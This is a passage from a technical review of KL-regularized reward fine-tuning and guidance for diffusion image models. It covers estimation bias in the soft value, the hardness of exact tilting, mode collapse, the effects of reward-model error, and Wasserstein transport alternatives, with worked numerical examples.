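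| Centered Reward Distillation | Match differences in reward | Implied KL to moving reference, plus fixed anchor | Fresh noise on finished images | Approximate tilt of a mixture of reference and guided model |
| Deterministic adjoint matching | Final reward | Size of the control | Fixed distribution; determines the sample | Generally not p* |
| GRAFT | Imitate accepted samples | Endpoint KL, implied by selection | Fresh noise on finished images | p_base tilted by the reshaped reward |
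| DiffusionNFT | Move toward good samples and away from bad | Implied by the size of the update | Fresh noise on finished images | Approximately p_old exp(2r/β) |

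## Theory: errors in estimating the soft value

The optimal sampler needs the gradient of the soft value at every partly denoised state, which can't be computed exactly for an image model. Guidance methods, which steer the sampler without changing the model's weights, estimate this gradient at each step from a few predictions of the final image. Some fine-tuning methods train on similar estimates. These estimates have systematic errors that remain even with smaller steps or longer training.

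### Four estimates of one number

Let α = 1, and suppose the base model, starting from a half-denoised state x, finishes with a reward r of 5 in 10 percent of runs and 0 in the rest. The average of exp(r) is 0.9 + 0.1 × 148.4 ≈ 15.7, so the soft value is log 15.7 ≈ 2.76. In the table, E_x is the average over the base model's completions from x.

| Estimate | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
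| Exact soft value | α log E_x[exp(r(X_1)/α)] | 2.76 |
| Mean reward | E_x[r(X_1)] | 0.50 |
| Reward of the predicted clean sample | r(E_x[X_1]) | Depends on the pictures |
| Plug-in with 8 samples | α log of the average of exp(r/α) over 8 completions | 1.83 on average |

The predicted clean sample takes the least compute to obtain. One call to the network gives the average completion, x + (1 − t) v(x, t), which the reward model then scores as if it were a finished picture. But an average of pictures may not resemble any of them. If pictures with a legible sign get the reward of 5, and the sign's position varies, the average is a blur with no legible sign and may score 0.

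The plug-in estimate is too low on average because small samples often miss the rare good outcome. In 43 percent of cases, none of eight completions earns a reward of 5, so the estimate is 0. With 32 completions, the average estimate rises to 2.58. With one completion, the logarithm and the exponential cancel, so the average estimate is just the mean reward, 0.5. A stronger push toward reward increases the shortfall. At α = 0.1, the soft value is 4.77, but the 8-sample estimate averages 2.74.

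The bias comes from taking the logarithm before averaging over enough completions. Training a network to predict exp(r/α) and taking the logarithm afterward avoids this bias in principle, because the network pools completions from many similar states. When α is small, Uehara and colleagues instead fit the network to the plain reward r for numerical stability.

Steering depends only on differences in soft value between states. An estimate that was too low by the same amount everywhere would do no harm, so the gradient has to be checked separately from the value itself.

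### Over-steering in the Gaussian case

Suppose the completions from x are Gaussian with mean m and variance q, and the reward is r(x) = −(x − a)², which is highest at the target point a. For a Gaussian base model, m depends on x, but q depends only on the time. Three of the estimates then have simple formulas:

Soft value: −(m − a)² / (1 + 2q/α) + constant

Mean reward: −(m − a)² − q

Reward of the predicted clean sample: −(m − a)²

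The mean reward and the reward of the predicted clean sample have the same gradient, which is too large by a factor of 1 + 2q/α. The one-sample plug-in estimate also has this gradient on average. All three therefore steer too strongly, even though the plug-in estimate of the soft value itself is too low.

The exact formula steers more gently because it gives more weight to high-reward completions, which lie closer to a and are the ones the steered sampler will go on to produce. The shortcuts are computed as if the base model would finish the sample without further steering, so each step corrects for a distance that later steps will correct again.

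*Are we really tilting?*, by Dandapanthula and Boffi, works out the consequences of this for any Gaussian base distribution under the memoryless schedule. They first show that as the sampler's steps get shorter, the randomness of the sampled completions averages out, leaving an ODE that follows the average estimated gradient, including its bias.

Let s² be the base variance along one principal axis, and let z = s²/α.

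| | Exact tilt | One-sample guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction of the way the mean moves toward a | 2z / (1 + 2z) | 2√z exp(−z) ∫₀^√z exp(y²) dy |
| Fraction of the variance that remains | 1 / (1 + 2z) | exp(−2z) |

The gap is small when the push toward reward is weak, and it widens quickly.

| s²/α | Mean: exact | Mean: one-sample | Variance: exact | Variance: one-sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
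| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.08 | 0.33 | 0.135 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 1.26 | 0.14 | 0.002 |

Once s²/α exceeds about 0.85, the mean overshoots the target. At s²/α = 3, almost no variety remains, although the exact tilt keeps a seventh of the variance.

This is reward over-optimization with a perfect reward function. Suppose the base distribution is standard normal, a = 1 and α = 1. One-sample guidance achieves an average reward of −0.14, compared with −0.44 for the exact tilt, but its KL divergence from the base model is 1.15 instead of 0.44. It therefore does worse on the full objective J, scoring −1.29 compared with −0.88 for the exact tilt. The loss of variety here comes entirely from the error in the estimate, though a developer who saw it might blame the reward model.

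The direction of the error depends on the reward's curvature. With a linear reward and a Gaussian base model, the mean reward has exactly the right gradient. When the reward curves upward, the shortcuts steer too little. For example, if the base distribution is standard normal, α = 1 and r(x) = x²/4, the variance should rise from 1 to 2, but one-sample guidance raises it only to 1.65.

### Why extra samples help so slowly

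With k completions, the plug-in gradient is a weighted average that gives more weight to completions with higher rewards. This moves the estimate in the right direction, but a weighted average cannot lie beyond the most extreme completion in the sample. Along any direction, the largest of k standard normal draws averages at most √(2 log k). The expected shift is therefore at most about 2 standard deviations with eight completions and 3.7 with a thousand. An expected shift of 5 standard deviations would need at least 268,000 completions.

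Dandapanthula and Boffi use this fact to bound the effect on the final distribution. They show that one can pair the outputs of k-sample guidance with those of one-sample guidance so that the two outputs in each pair are at most a constant times √log k apart. They conclude that fixing the problem takes exponentially many samples.

That conclusion is too strong for a single coordinate near the target. If the completions have variance 1, α = 1 and their mean is 1 away from a, the exact weighting shifts the average completion by only 0.67 standard deviations, and eight samples are enough to reproduce most of that shift. Only states far from a need exponentially many samples.

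But in high dimensions, nearly every state can be far away in this sense. The limit of √(2 log k) applies to the length of the whole shift across all coordinates. If a reward required a shift of just 0.1 standard deviations in each of Stable Diffusion 1.5's 16,384 coordinates, and the coordinates were independent, the total shift would be 12.8 standard deviations. Reaching it would take more than 10³⁵ samples.

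### Damping

Since the one-sample gradient is too large by a known factor in the Gaussian case, one can divide by that factor. Dandapanthula and Boffi call this reward damping. It amounts to replacing the temperature α with

α_t = α + 2q_t, where q_t = s²(1 − t)² / ((1 − t)² + t²s²)

Here q_t is the variance of the completions at time t, which shrinks to zero by the end of sampling. With s = 1 and α = 1, the effective temperature is 3 at the start, 2 halfway through and 1.02 at t = 0.9. The sampler therefore steers weakly early on, when the possible completions still vary widely, and at nearly full strength near the end.

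For a Gaussian with the same variance in every direction, damping recovers the exact tilt with a single sample per step, which no constant temperature does. For example, when s²/α = 1, raising α by 82 percent gives the correct variance but moves the mean 77 percent of the way to a, while the exact tilt moves it 67 percent.

A single schedule cannot be right for axes with different variances, and nobody knows these variances for an image distribution. Dandapanthula and Boffi therefore tune s by trial when applying damping to the image model FLUX.1.

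### Opposite errors that do not cancel

The initial-value bias moves the mean too little and leaves too much variance, while one-sample guidance does the reverse. A sampler with less noise than the memoryless schedule has both errors, and Dandapanthula and Boffi's formulas for the combination show that they offset each other imperfectly. At s²/α = 1, the variance is correct when the noise level makes the squared correlation between start and finish 0.45, but the mean then moves only 50 percent of the way to a, instead of 67 percent.

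A method with two biases can therefore look exact when a test measures only one property of its output. In this example, a measure of variety would match that of p*, and only the mean would differ.

### Choosing between distant modes

Damping corrects the spread within one cluster of outputs, or mode, but does not help a sampler choose between modes. Dandapanthula and Boffi illustrate this with a base model that produces numbers near −μ or near μ with equal probability, and a reward of 0 for positive numbers and −R for negative ones. Under the tilted distribution, a positive number has probability 1/(1 + exp(−R/α)), which is 88 percent at R = 2 and α = 1. Plug-in guidance leaves the probability at 50 percent, however many samples it uses, because the reward is flat on both sides of zero. Its gradient is therefore zero at every sampled completion, and so is the guidance.

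The proof relies on that flatness. The soft value itself is not flat, because moving a half-denoised state toward the positive side makes positive completions more likely. Differentiating the reward of each sampled completion misses this effect when the reward jumps at a boundary. With a smooth reward, the gradient includes the effect, though mostly through the rare completions that lie between the modes. In a test with a smooth, bump-shaped reward near the positive mode, one-sample guidance leaned toward that mode.

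Even then, an estimate from a few samples gives distant modes too little influence. Exact guidance weights each mode by its exponentiated reward, so a mode with very high reward can attract the sampler from far away. But completions sampled from a state near one mode seldom reach another, however high the reward there.

Best-of-n sampling runs the sampler n times and keeps the output with the highest reward. It avoids the problem by comparing finished samples. In the two-mode example, it returns the worse mode only if all n runs end there, so it returns the better mode with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. At R = 2 and α = 1, three runs give 87.5 percent, close to the correct 88 percent.

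That match depends on choosing n to suit the rewards. If R were 0.01, the tilted distribution would still be split almost evenly between the modes, but best-of-three would pick the better mode 87.5 percent of the time because it uses only the ranking of the outputs. Best-of-n also favors the highest rewards within each mode, which adds to the over-concentration that damping is meant to correct. Combining damping with best-of-n approximately corrects both faults, and in a checkerboard test this came much closer to p* than plug-in guidance did.

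### What carries over to fine-tuning

A guidance method makes these errors each time it generates a sample, whereas fine-tuning a network on the same estimates builds the errors into its weights. More training then only makes the network fit the biased target more closely.

Whether a method inherits the error depends on which completions it averages over. Differentiating the definition of the soft value gives

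∇V_t(x) = E_tuned[Jᵀ ∇r(X_1) | X_t = x]

where J describes how the finished sample would respond to a small displacement of x under the base drift, with the later noise held fixed. The average is over the completions of the optimally tuned sampler. One-sample guidance averages the same quantity over the base model's completions, which lie further from the target in the Gaussian example.

Adjoint Matching samples its paths from the current tuned model, so it averages over the right completions once training reaches the optimum. It also doesn't take the logarithm of a small-sample estimate, so its fixed point is the exact control, with no plug-in error. Until training reaches that point, its target depends on a partly tuned model.

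DiffusionNFT, by contrast, follows the gradient of the mean reward, so in the earlier Gaussian example one round shrinks the variance by the same amount as one-sample guidance. Several weak rounds come closer to the exact tilt because each new round draws its completions from a model that earlier rounds have tuned.

A method with the right fixed point can still fail when modes are far apart. The two-level reward above has zero gradient on every path, so Adjoint Matching would leave the model unchanged. Reinforcement-learning methods such as DPOK compare the rewards of finished samples and don't need the reward's gradient, so they can still make the higher-reward mode more common.

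### Learned value models

One can train a network once to predict the soft value of a noisy state, instead of sampling completions at each step. But reward models are trained on enormous numbers of clean images, and training an equally good model from scratch on noisy ones would be expensive.

*Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* describes StitchVM, a method that takes less computation. It joins the early layers of a diffusion model, which can already process noisy pictures, to the later layers of an existing reward model. To choose where to join them, it tries many pairs of layers. For each pair, it fits a linear map from the diffusion model's features of a noisy picture to the reward model's features of the clean one, and it keeps the pair with the smallest error. A short round of training then teaches the combined network to predict, from the noisy picture, the original reward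 model's score for the clean one.

The whole process takes about 10 GPU-hours for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with 512 × 512 pictures and a standard reward model. Stitching preserves much of the reward model's accuracy. HPSv3, which predicts which of two pictures people prefer, is right 85.5 percent of the time on clean pictures from one benchmark. The stitched version is right 84.9 percent of the time at t = 0.75 and 75.7 percent at t = 0.1, where the picture is mostly noise.

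The prediction that minimizes squared error is the mean reward, not the soft value. The StitchVM paper chooses this target because it makes training more stable, and notes that the two agree to leading order in the scale of the reward. That approximation is accurate when rewards vary little compared with α. In the example at the start of this section, the mean reward is 0.5 and the soft value is 2.76. In the Gaussian case, replacing the soft value in the optimal control with a perfectly trained model of the mean reward would give the same results as one-sample guidance. At s²/α = 1, 13.5 percent of the variance would be left instead of 33 percent. A learned model has one advantage over differentiating sampled completions, because its predictions change gradually with the noisy state even when the reward jumps. Its gradient can therefore point toward a better mode.

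StitchVM also speeds up fine-tuning, because training can stop each sampling run at a noisy state and use the predicted value in place of the final reward. With DiffusionNFT, this cut compute from 192 to 85 GPU-hours and left the scores almost unchanged. With DRaFT, it cut compute by about a quarter and raised the score on GenEval, a test of whether pictures contain what the prompt asks for, from 0.53 to 0.69 in one setting. DRaFT normally trains only the last few steps, because gradients through long runs are unstable, but with StitchVM it can train the early ones too. These scores measure quality and prompt-following, not whether the tuned model samples from p*.

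### Looking ahead with flow maps

Flow maps reduce the computation needed for each completion. A flow map is a network that jumps from a half-denoised state to a finished sample in one or a few steps, instead of running the rest of the sampler. Some flow maps, such as those in *Meta Flow Maps*, also take fresh noise as input and produce a random completion. They make it practical to use more samples, and the estimate becomes exact as the number of samples goes to infinity, but the slow √log k improvement remains.

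Other methods use the single endpoint that the ODE would reach. Dandapanthula and Boffi analyze one of these, flow map reward guidance, which adds the gradient of the endpoint's reward, divided by α, to the velocity. For the Gaussian example, the mean moves a fraction 1 − exp(−πs/α) of the way to a, and a fraction exp(−2πs/α) of the variance remains. With s = 1 and α = 1, the mean moves 96 percent of the way and 0.2 percent of the variance remains.

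This method never overshoots the target, but it reduces variety more than one-sample guidance does unless the base variance exceeds π², about 9.9. Damping does not fix this, because the guidance has one term that pulls samples together and another that shifts their mean, and no single time-dependent factor corrects both.

### No efficient estimate works in general

All of these shortcuts fail in some cases, which raises the possibility that a better estimator would always succeed. Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026), in *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards*, show that this is almost certainly impossible. They assume a perfect base model, with exact scores at every noise level, and a very simple reward:

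r(x) = −c (w · x)²

This reward, a rank-one concave quadratic, depends on a single weighted sum of the coordinates and is highest when that sum is zero. They prove that no efficient algorithm can sample approximately from the tilted distribution for every base model and every reward of this form unless NP ⊆ BPP. "Efficient" means the running time grows at most polynomially with the number of coordinates and the size of the region that contains the data. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and BPP is the class that randomized algorithms can solve efficiently with a small chance of error. Most computer scientists believe that some NP problems are not in BPP.

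The proof turns the partition problem, which is known to be hard, into a tilting problem. The task in the partition problem is to decide whether a list w of d whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. Let x be the vector with entry +1 for each number in one group and −1 for each number in the other. The sums are equal exactly when w · x = 0. For example, the list 1, 2, 3 can be split into {1, 2} and {3}, since 1 + 2 − 3 = 0.

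The base model picks each sign independently at random, so its scores are easy to compute. With c = d + 5 and α = 1, an equal split has a reward of 0 and a weight of 1. In every other split, the sum is a nonzero whole number, so the reward is at most −(d + 5) and the weight at most exp(−(d + 5)). There are at most 2^d such splits, so their total weight is less than 1/200. If an equal split exists, equal splits therefore make up more than 99 percent of the tilted distribution, and a sampler for p* would find one almost immediately.

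An efficient and accurate estimate of ∇V would give such a sampler. Under the memoryless schedule, the score of the tilted distribution at each noise level is the base score plus ∇V/α, and exact scores are enough to sample efficiently. So no soft-value estimator can be both efficient and accurate for every base model and reward.

The same limit applies to fine-tuning, because training followed by sampling is also an algorithm. Adjoint Matching has the correct fixed point, but unless NP ⊆ BPP, it must take impractically long to reach it in the worst case. The difficulty is in finding the right weights, since a small network that samples from p* may well exist even in such cases. For example, if a list of numbers can be split equally in only one way, a tiny network could output that split.

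### Which rewards are tractable

Linear rewards are easy for any base model with exact scores. If r(x) = c · x, the score of the tilted distribution at time t is

∇log p_t(x + (1 − t)²c/(αt)) + c/(αt)

This is the base score at a shifted point plus a constant vector, so the sampler needs no training or sampled completions. Moitra and colleagues say this simple result seems to have gone unnoticed.

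Linear tilts can also handle some curved rewards. The average of exp(zy) over a standard normal variable z is exp(y²/2), so tilting by an upward-curving quadratic is the same as choosing a random linear reward from a suitable distribution and tilting by that. Finding this distribution requires a grid with one dimension for each direction in which the reward curves. The amount of computation therefore grows exponentially with the number of these directions, but only polynomially with the size of the picture.

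In a second paper, *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment*, the same team (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026) generalizes the method to other convex rewards. The algorithm covers the reward function with tangent planes. Each plane corresponds to a linear tilt, and a mixture of these tilts gives approximate samples. The algorithm then rejects some samples at random to correct the proportions. If the reward depends on m directions, changes by at most L per unit of distance and covers a region of radius R, (1 + 4LR)^m planes are enough. With LR = 5, this is 441 planes for two directions and about 17 trillion for ten.

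This approach cannot handle a concave reward, because the logarithm of a sum of exponentials of linear functions is always convex. Concave rewards become tractable if the KL penalty is replaced with one that measures how far samples move.

| Reward | Exact tilting for every base model |
|---|---|
| Linear | Efficient |
| Convex, depends on a few directions | Efficient, but the cost is exponential in the number of directions |
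| Convex quadratic in many directions | Not efficient unless NP ⊆ BPP |
| Concave quadratic in one direction | Not efficient unless NP ⊆ BPP, if coefficients may be exponentially large |

The condition on the last row matters because ordinary methods solve the partition problem quickly unless the numbers are enormous. The theorem therefore does not rule out an algorithm whose running time grows polynomially with the size of the reward's coefficients, although Moitra and colleagues think one is unlikely. For convex quadratics in many directions, they prove hardness even for algorithms allowed that much time.

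These are worst-case results, and typical fine-tuning problems may be easier. For any base model and any reward that varies by at most D over all outputs, rejection sampling from the base model needs at most exp(D/α) draws on average per accepted sample. With D = 2 and α = 0.5, this is about 55 draws. The problem is hard only when good outputs are extremely rare under the base model and the reward overwhelmingly favors them. The base model in the proof also has 2^d isolated outputs, with no structure to help a sampler find the good ones. Similar pictures often have similar rewards, which could make the search easier.

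There is no guarantee in the other direction either. A typical image reward is a neural network that is neither linear nor convex in the image. Even the aesthetic score in the experiments of Uehara and colleagues, which applies a simple predictor to features from the image model CLIP, is a complicated function of the pixels. Real base models also have errors in their scores. These errors may be small on average for the model's usual outputs, but a strong tilt sends the sampler to unusual regions, where the errors can be much larger.

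## Theory: what an exact tilt keeps and loses

Suppose fine-tuning overcomes every estimation problem, so its samples follow p* exactly. The formula for p* then implies that some properties of the pretrained distribution must survive, while others can still disappear.

### Three guarantees

An exact tilt gives zero probability to any output that has zero probability under the base model, because the weight exp(r(x)/α) is finite. This depends on J's use of the reverse divergence, KL(p || p_base), as its penalty. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2025) shows that with a penalty on the forward divergence, KL(p_base || p), the optimum can give probability to outputs that the base model never produces, if their rewards are high enough.

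This protection is only a matter of degree for image samplers that inject Gaussian noise. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) compares the two divergences for a standard Gaussian base model and a tuned model that sends 5 percent of its samples to an invented cluster six standard deviations away. The cluster adds 0.70 to the reverse divergence, which grows with the square of the distance, and 0.05 to the forward divergence, which barely depends on distance. Under an exact tilt, an output six standard deviations from the center needs a reward advantage of 18α to become as likely as one at the center. At α = 0.1 that is 1.8, which a flawed reward model might well assign.

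As in the three-output example, outputs with equal rewards keep their relative odds. The distribution within each reward level is therefore exactly the base model's. For any feature f and reward level c,

p*(f | r = c) = p_base(f | r = c)

Suppose the reward measures only sharpness, and 30 percent of the base model's pictures show dogs at every level of sharpness. After tuning, 30 percent still show dogs. Now suppose instead that dogs appear in half of the sharp pictures and a tenth of the blurred ones. Tuning makes sharp pictures more common, so dogs become more common too. If the base model produces equally many sharp and blurred pictures, the reward gap between them is 1, and α = 0.5, the share of pictures with dogs rises from 30 to 45 percent. Dogs still appear in half of the sharp pictures.

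Finally, if all rewards lie between 0 and R, no event's probability changes by more than a factor of exp(R/α). Every weight lies between 1 and exp(R/α), so their average Z does too. The ratio p*(x)/p_base(x) is a weight divided by Z, which puts it between exp(−R/α) and exp(R/α). Summing over all outputs in an event A gives

exp(−R/α) p_base(A) ≤ p*(A) ≤ exp(R/α) p_base(A)

With R = 1 and α = 0.5, the factor is 7.4. A defect that the base model produces once in a million pictures appears at most 7.4 times in a million, no matter how wrongly the reward model scores it.

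### What low temperatures allow

These guarantees weaken quickly as α falls. At α = 0.1, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds between two outputs by about 22,000. GX-Chen and colleagues give a more extreme example from language-model training, where α = 0.001 is common. At that value, a reward gap of only 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7 × 10⁴³.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum gives every output a positive probability if the base model does, and concludes that the model cannot collapse. The proof is correct, but a model that gives an output a probability of 10⁻⁴³ has collapsed in practice, because that output will never appear.

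A different problem is that an exact tilt preserves the odds between outputs with equal rewards. If a base model has two equally good modes and produces one 99 times as often as the other, the tuned model will too, at every temperature α. Lowering α makes bad outputs rarer but doesn't change this ratio. Making the two modes equally common would take an extra reward of α log 99, or about 4.6α, for the rarer one.

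### Collapse as the correct answer

The reverse KL divergence penalizes a model for dropping a mode, but the penalty can be small if the mode is rare. When a model drops a mode that holds a fraction m of the tilted distribution, the remaining outputs must absorb the lost probability, which raises their terms in the divergence and lowers J by at least −α log(1 − m). This bound is 0.69α for a mode with half the probability and 0.01α for one with 1 percent, so a training run could lose many rare modes with almost no effect on its objective. Many researchers blame lost variety on the reverse KL divergence, which they call "mode-seeking". *TMPO* (2026), which presents a method for keeping tuned diffusion models diverse, argues that a model can collapse to one mode without penalty because outputs with zero probability add nothing to the divergence, but this overlooks the increase in the remaining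 terms.

*TMPO* also uses Pinsker's inequality, by which two distributions with a small KL divergence in either direction assign similar probabilities to every event. The paper presents this as an advantage of the forward divergence, but a small reverse divergence from the target gives the same assurance.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) draws nearly the opposite lesson from mode-seeking, arguing that training with the reverse divergence can move one mode toward higher reward while leaving the others intact, which preserves the model's earlier knowledge. An exact tilt leaves the distribution within a mode unchanged if all the mode's outputs have the same reward, but the mode's share of the samples shrinks when another mode's share grows.

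GX-Chen and colleagues trace the mode-seeking intuition to models too simple for their target. A single bell curve cannot fit a distribution with two peaks, so minimizing the reverse divergence fits it to one peak, while minimizing the forward divergence spreads it over both. A large network can represent both peaks, so either divergence is smallest when the model matches the target, and the target's shape determines whether the model collapses. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that common training settings specify a target with essentially one mode, so even a perfect optimizer would produce a collapsed model.

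Their two-mode simulation shows how sensitive the target is to α. One mode has a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the base model. The other has a higher reward, 1.0, but a log-probability of −5.95. The two are equally likely when

α = (1 − 0.75) / (5.95 − 4.05) ≈ 0.132

At α = 0.15, the mode favored by the pretrained model is still slightly more probable than the higher-reward mode. The higher-reward mode is 1.8 times as probable as the other at α = 0.10, and 10 billion times as probable at α = 0.01.

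Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the reward. It first sets a threshold for good outputs and picks an anchor z, the good output that the base model is most likely to produce. Every good output x then receives the reward

r(z) + α [log p_base(z) − log p_base(x)]

Putting this into the tilt cancels p_base(x), so all good outputs become equally likely. In the 1:99 example, the rare mode gets the required extra 4.6α. Outputs below the threshold keep their original rewards.

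GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA on three kinds of task. In the simplest, a language model with 3 billion parameters had to answer 1 or 2 and earned the same reward for both. With ordinary KL penalties, all but one of the runs ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the base model favored. With MARA, many runs gave both answers about equally often and still earned nearly full reward. On creative questions, the better version of MARA produced an average of 4.6 distinct kinds of answer per question, compared with 4.0 for both the base model and GRPO, but a measure of variety in meaning did not improve. On two drug-design tasks, MARA found slightly more high-scoring molecules than the standard method, but they were not clearly more varied in structure.

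Above MARA's threshold, the base model no longer serves as a prior, so a picture that the reward model wrongly scores highly becomes as likely as a good one, however improbable it is under the base model. MARA is also difficult to apply to diffusion models because it requires log p_base for each finished sample.

### Is the objective to blame?

The experiment with 1 and 2 supports the remedy better than it supports the diagnosis. An exact tilt would have kept the base model's odds between the two answers, so it could not have made the less likely answer the only one. GX-Chen and colleagues report that most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, the more likely answer. But some settled on 2, so something else in the training must have contributed to the collapse.

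Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation. If a model's probabilities are a softmax of adjustable scores, gradient ascent on the average reward changes the log-odds between outputs i and j at the rate

p_i a_i − p_j a_j

where a is an output's reward minus the current average. Take two correct answers with probabilities 0.6 and 0.2, and a wrong one with 0.2. With rewards of 1, 1 and 0, both correct answers have a = 0.2, so the rates are 0.12 and 0.04. The more common answer pulls ahead although the rewards are equal.

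Sinha and colleagues say that a KL penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning. That is too pessimistic for exact gradients, because p* is the only stationary point that keeps every output for any α > 0. Their claim is more convincing for real training, because the pull back toward p* is weak at α = 0.001, and once an answer stops appearing in the sampled batches, there are no samples of it to raise its probability again.

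One proposed correction divides each reward by the frequency of its outcome within the batch. Without a KL penalty, training then settles where probabilities are proportional to rewards. On a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, this method recovered all four, while GRPO concentrated on one. But it needs outcomes that repeat. Every image in a batch is different, so all the frequencies are equal and the correction has no effect unless someone first sorts the images into categories.

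Errors in the KL gradient may also contribute to collapse. Shah and colleagues compared several implementations of the gradient by training two language models on mathematics problems. The correct implementation gave the best results on mathematics and on science questions outside the training data, while some of the incorrect ones made training unstable. A collapsed model is therefore weak evidence about the tilted distribution unless the training code optimized the intended objective.

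Defenders of the KL objective can also reply that it doesn't require a collapsed target, because the target's shape depends on α and the reward. The 2026 conference version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* is largely consistent with this despite its title, since its abstract limits the claim of mode collapse to "common settings" such as weak regularization.

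Suppose good outputs differ in reward by at most 0.1, and a developer wants tilting to change the odds between them by no more than a factor of 3. This requires α ≥ 0.1/log 3 ≈ 0.09. The developer also wants bad outputs, which score at least 1 lower, to become at least 1,000 times rarer relative to good ones. This requires α ≤ 1/log 1000 ≈ 0.145. Any temperature between these limits works. If good outputs differed by 0.3, the lower limit would be 0.27 and no temperature would work. The developer would then have to change the reward, for example by capping it at the level where outputs are good enough.

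Neither choice changes the 1:99 odds between equally good modes, and whether those odds should change depends on the goal. GX-Chen and colleagues want every high-reward output to have a high probability. This makes sense in drug discovery, where a rare good molecule is worth as much as a common one. But if the goal is to keep what the model learned in pretraining, those odds are part of that knowledge, and a Bayesian update should leave them unchanged when the evidence favors neither mode.

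### When the reward is wrong

Suppose the reward model reports r(x) + e(x), where r is the true reward and e is the error. The exact tilt is then

p_wrong(x) ∝ p*(x) exp(e(x)/α)

Error in the reward tilts the correct distribution a second time. Any difference in error between outputs counts as evidence, with the same weight as an equal difference in real quality.

Suppose one base-model picture in 10,000 contains a certain artifact, and the reward model scores these pictures 1 too high. If they would otherwise be of average quality, their share after an exact tilt depends heavily on α:

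| Temperature α | Share of pictures with the artifact |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 0.07% |
| 0.2 | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 69% |

Nothing has gone wrong in the optimization here. A more accurate training algorithm would only reproduce the artifact more faithfully.

Small errors in the reward model can also destroy variety without visible loss of quality. If every error is at most ε, the tuned model's score on the true objective J is within 2ε of the maximum at any temperature, because swapping one reward for the other changes any model's score by at most ε and the comparison needs two swaps. But suppose two modes are equally good and equally common, and the reward model overrates one of them by 0.1. At α = 0.01, the exact tilt favors that mode by 22,000 to 1. The true objective falls by only 0.007, so a developer who tracks it is unlikely to notice that the other mode has almost disappeared.

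### Moving samples instead of reweighting them

The transport penalty in deterministic adjoint matching is based on an alternative notion of closeness, in which a tuned model is close to the base model if each sample moves only a short distance. The squared Wasserstein distance W₂² measures this as the smallest average squared distance between paired samples, over all ways of pairing samples from one distribution with samples from the other.

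In *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment*, Moitra and colleagues study the objective

E_p[r(x)] − λ W₂²(p, p_base)

where λ is the price of distance. A pairing says where each base sample goes, and the best destination for one sample does not depend on the others. Each base sample y therefore moves to the point x that maximizes r(x) − λ|x − y|².

They compare the two approaches on an equal mixture of two Gaussians centered at −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.7. The reward is r(x) = −0.15(x − 2)², which peaks at the center of the right mode. With α = 1, tilting multiplies the left mode's weight by about 0.12 relative to the right mode's, so the left mode ends up with 11 percent of the samples and the right with 89 percent. With λ = 0.15, the best destination for a sample at y is halfway between y and 2, or 1 + y/2. The left mode therefore moves to 0, the right one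 stays at 2, and each keeps half of the samples.

| | Base | Tilt | Transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centers of the modes | −2 and 2 | −1.49 and 2 | 0 and 2 |
| Share of samples | 50% and 50% | 11% and 89% | 50% and 50% |
| Standard deviation within each mode | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Average reward | −1.27 | −0.26 | −0.32 |
| Samples between −0.35 and 0.35 | 0.9% | 0.9% | 34% |

Tilting and transport give similar average rewards but different distributions. Tilting makes one mode rare and leaves its contents mostly unchanged. Transport keeps both modes equally common, halves the variety within each, and moves one of them into a region that the base model almost never samples. If the modes were pictures of cats and dogs, the tilted model would draw fewer cats. The transported model would still draw dogs half the time, but the rest of its pictures would show animals halfway between cats and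 dogs.

With rewards between 0 and R, a transport penalty guarantees that no sample moves farther than √(R/λ). Staying put incurs no penalty, so a sample moves only if the gain in reward covers the penalty for moving. How much this protects depends on how distance is measured. If tiny changes to a picture can fool the reward model, the transport penalty for those changes is almost zero, whereas a KL penalty is high if the altered pictures are very unlikely under the base model.

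The choice of penalty also changes which problems computers can solve efficiently. For a concave reward, such as the one in the example, r(x) − λ|x − y|² has a single peak, which standard methods find quickly. Exact KL tilting can be intractable for such rewards. If the reward depends on only a few directions, a computer can search those directions exhaustively, whatever the reward's shape. Convex quadratic rewards that depend on many directions are still hard. Moitra and colleagues prove this for a version with a fixed limit on the distance. They show that an efficient algorithm for it would solve MAX-CUT, the problem of splitting a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A typical image reward is neither concave nor low-dimensional, so neither positive result applies directly.

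### Wasserstein-Tilted Flow Maps

Mammadov and colleagues turn transport into a fine-tuning method, Wasserstein-Tilted Flow Maps (WTF). They add a control u to the velocity of the base ODE, which avoids running a second model to move finished samples. They penalize ½∫|u|² dt, the effort needed to steer a given starting point to a new endpoint. For standard Gaussian data and the simple blend, this effort is |y − x|²/π, where x is the endpoint under the base ODE and y is the new one.

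This is the objective of deterministic adjoint matching with a quadratic cost. The transport problem is also the limit of the fixed-start problem for noisy samplers as the noise goes to zero, if α shrinks in proportion to σ² so that the control cost stays finite.

The base model must be a flow map that can jump between any two times. Each training update jumps from the noise to a random time t, then to a later time, then to the finished sample. This gives an estimate of the reward minus the penalty for the remaining steering. The gradient of this estimate at time t becomes the target for the control there, and another loss term keeps the long jumps consistent with the new velocity. In theory, each exact round improves the objective until it reaches the optimum. For images, Mammadov and colleagues use a simpler gradient that leaves out how the endpoint responds to changes at time t. This improved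 reward and variety in their tests, but the proof does not cover it.

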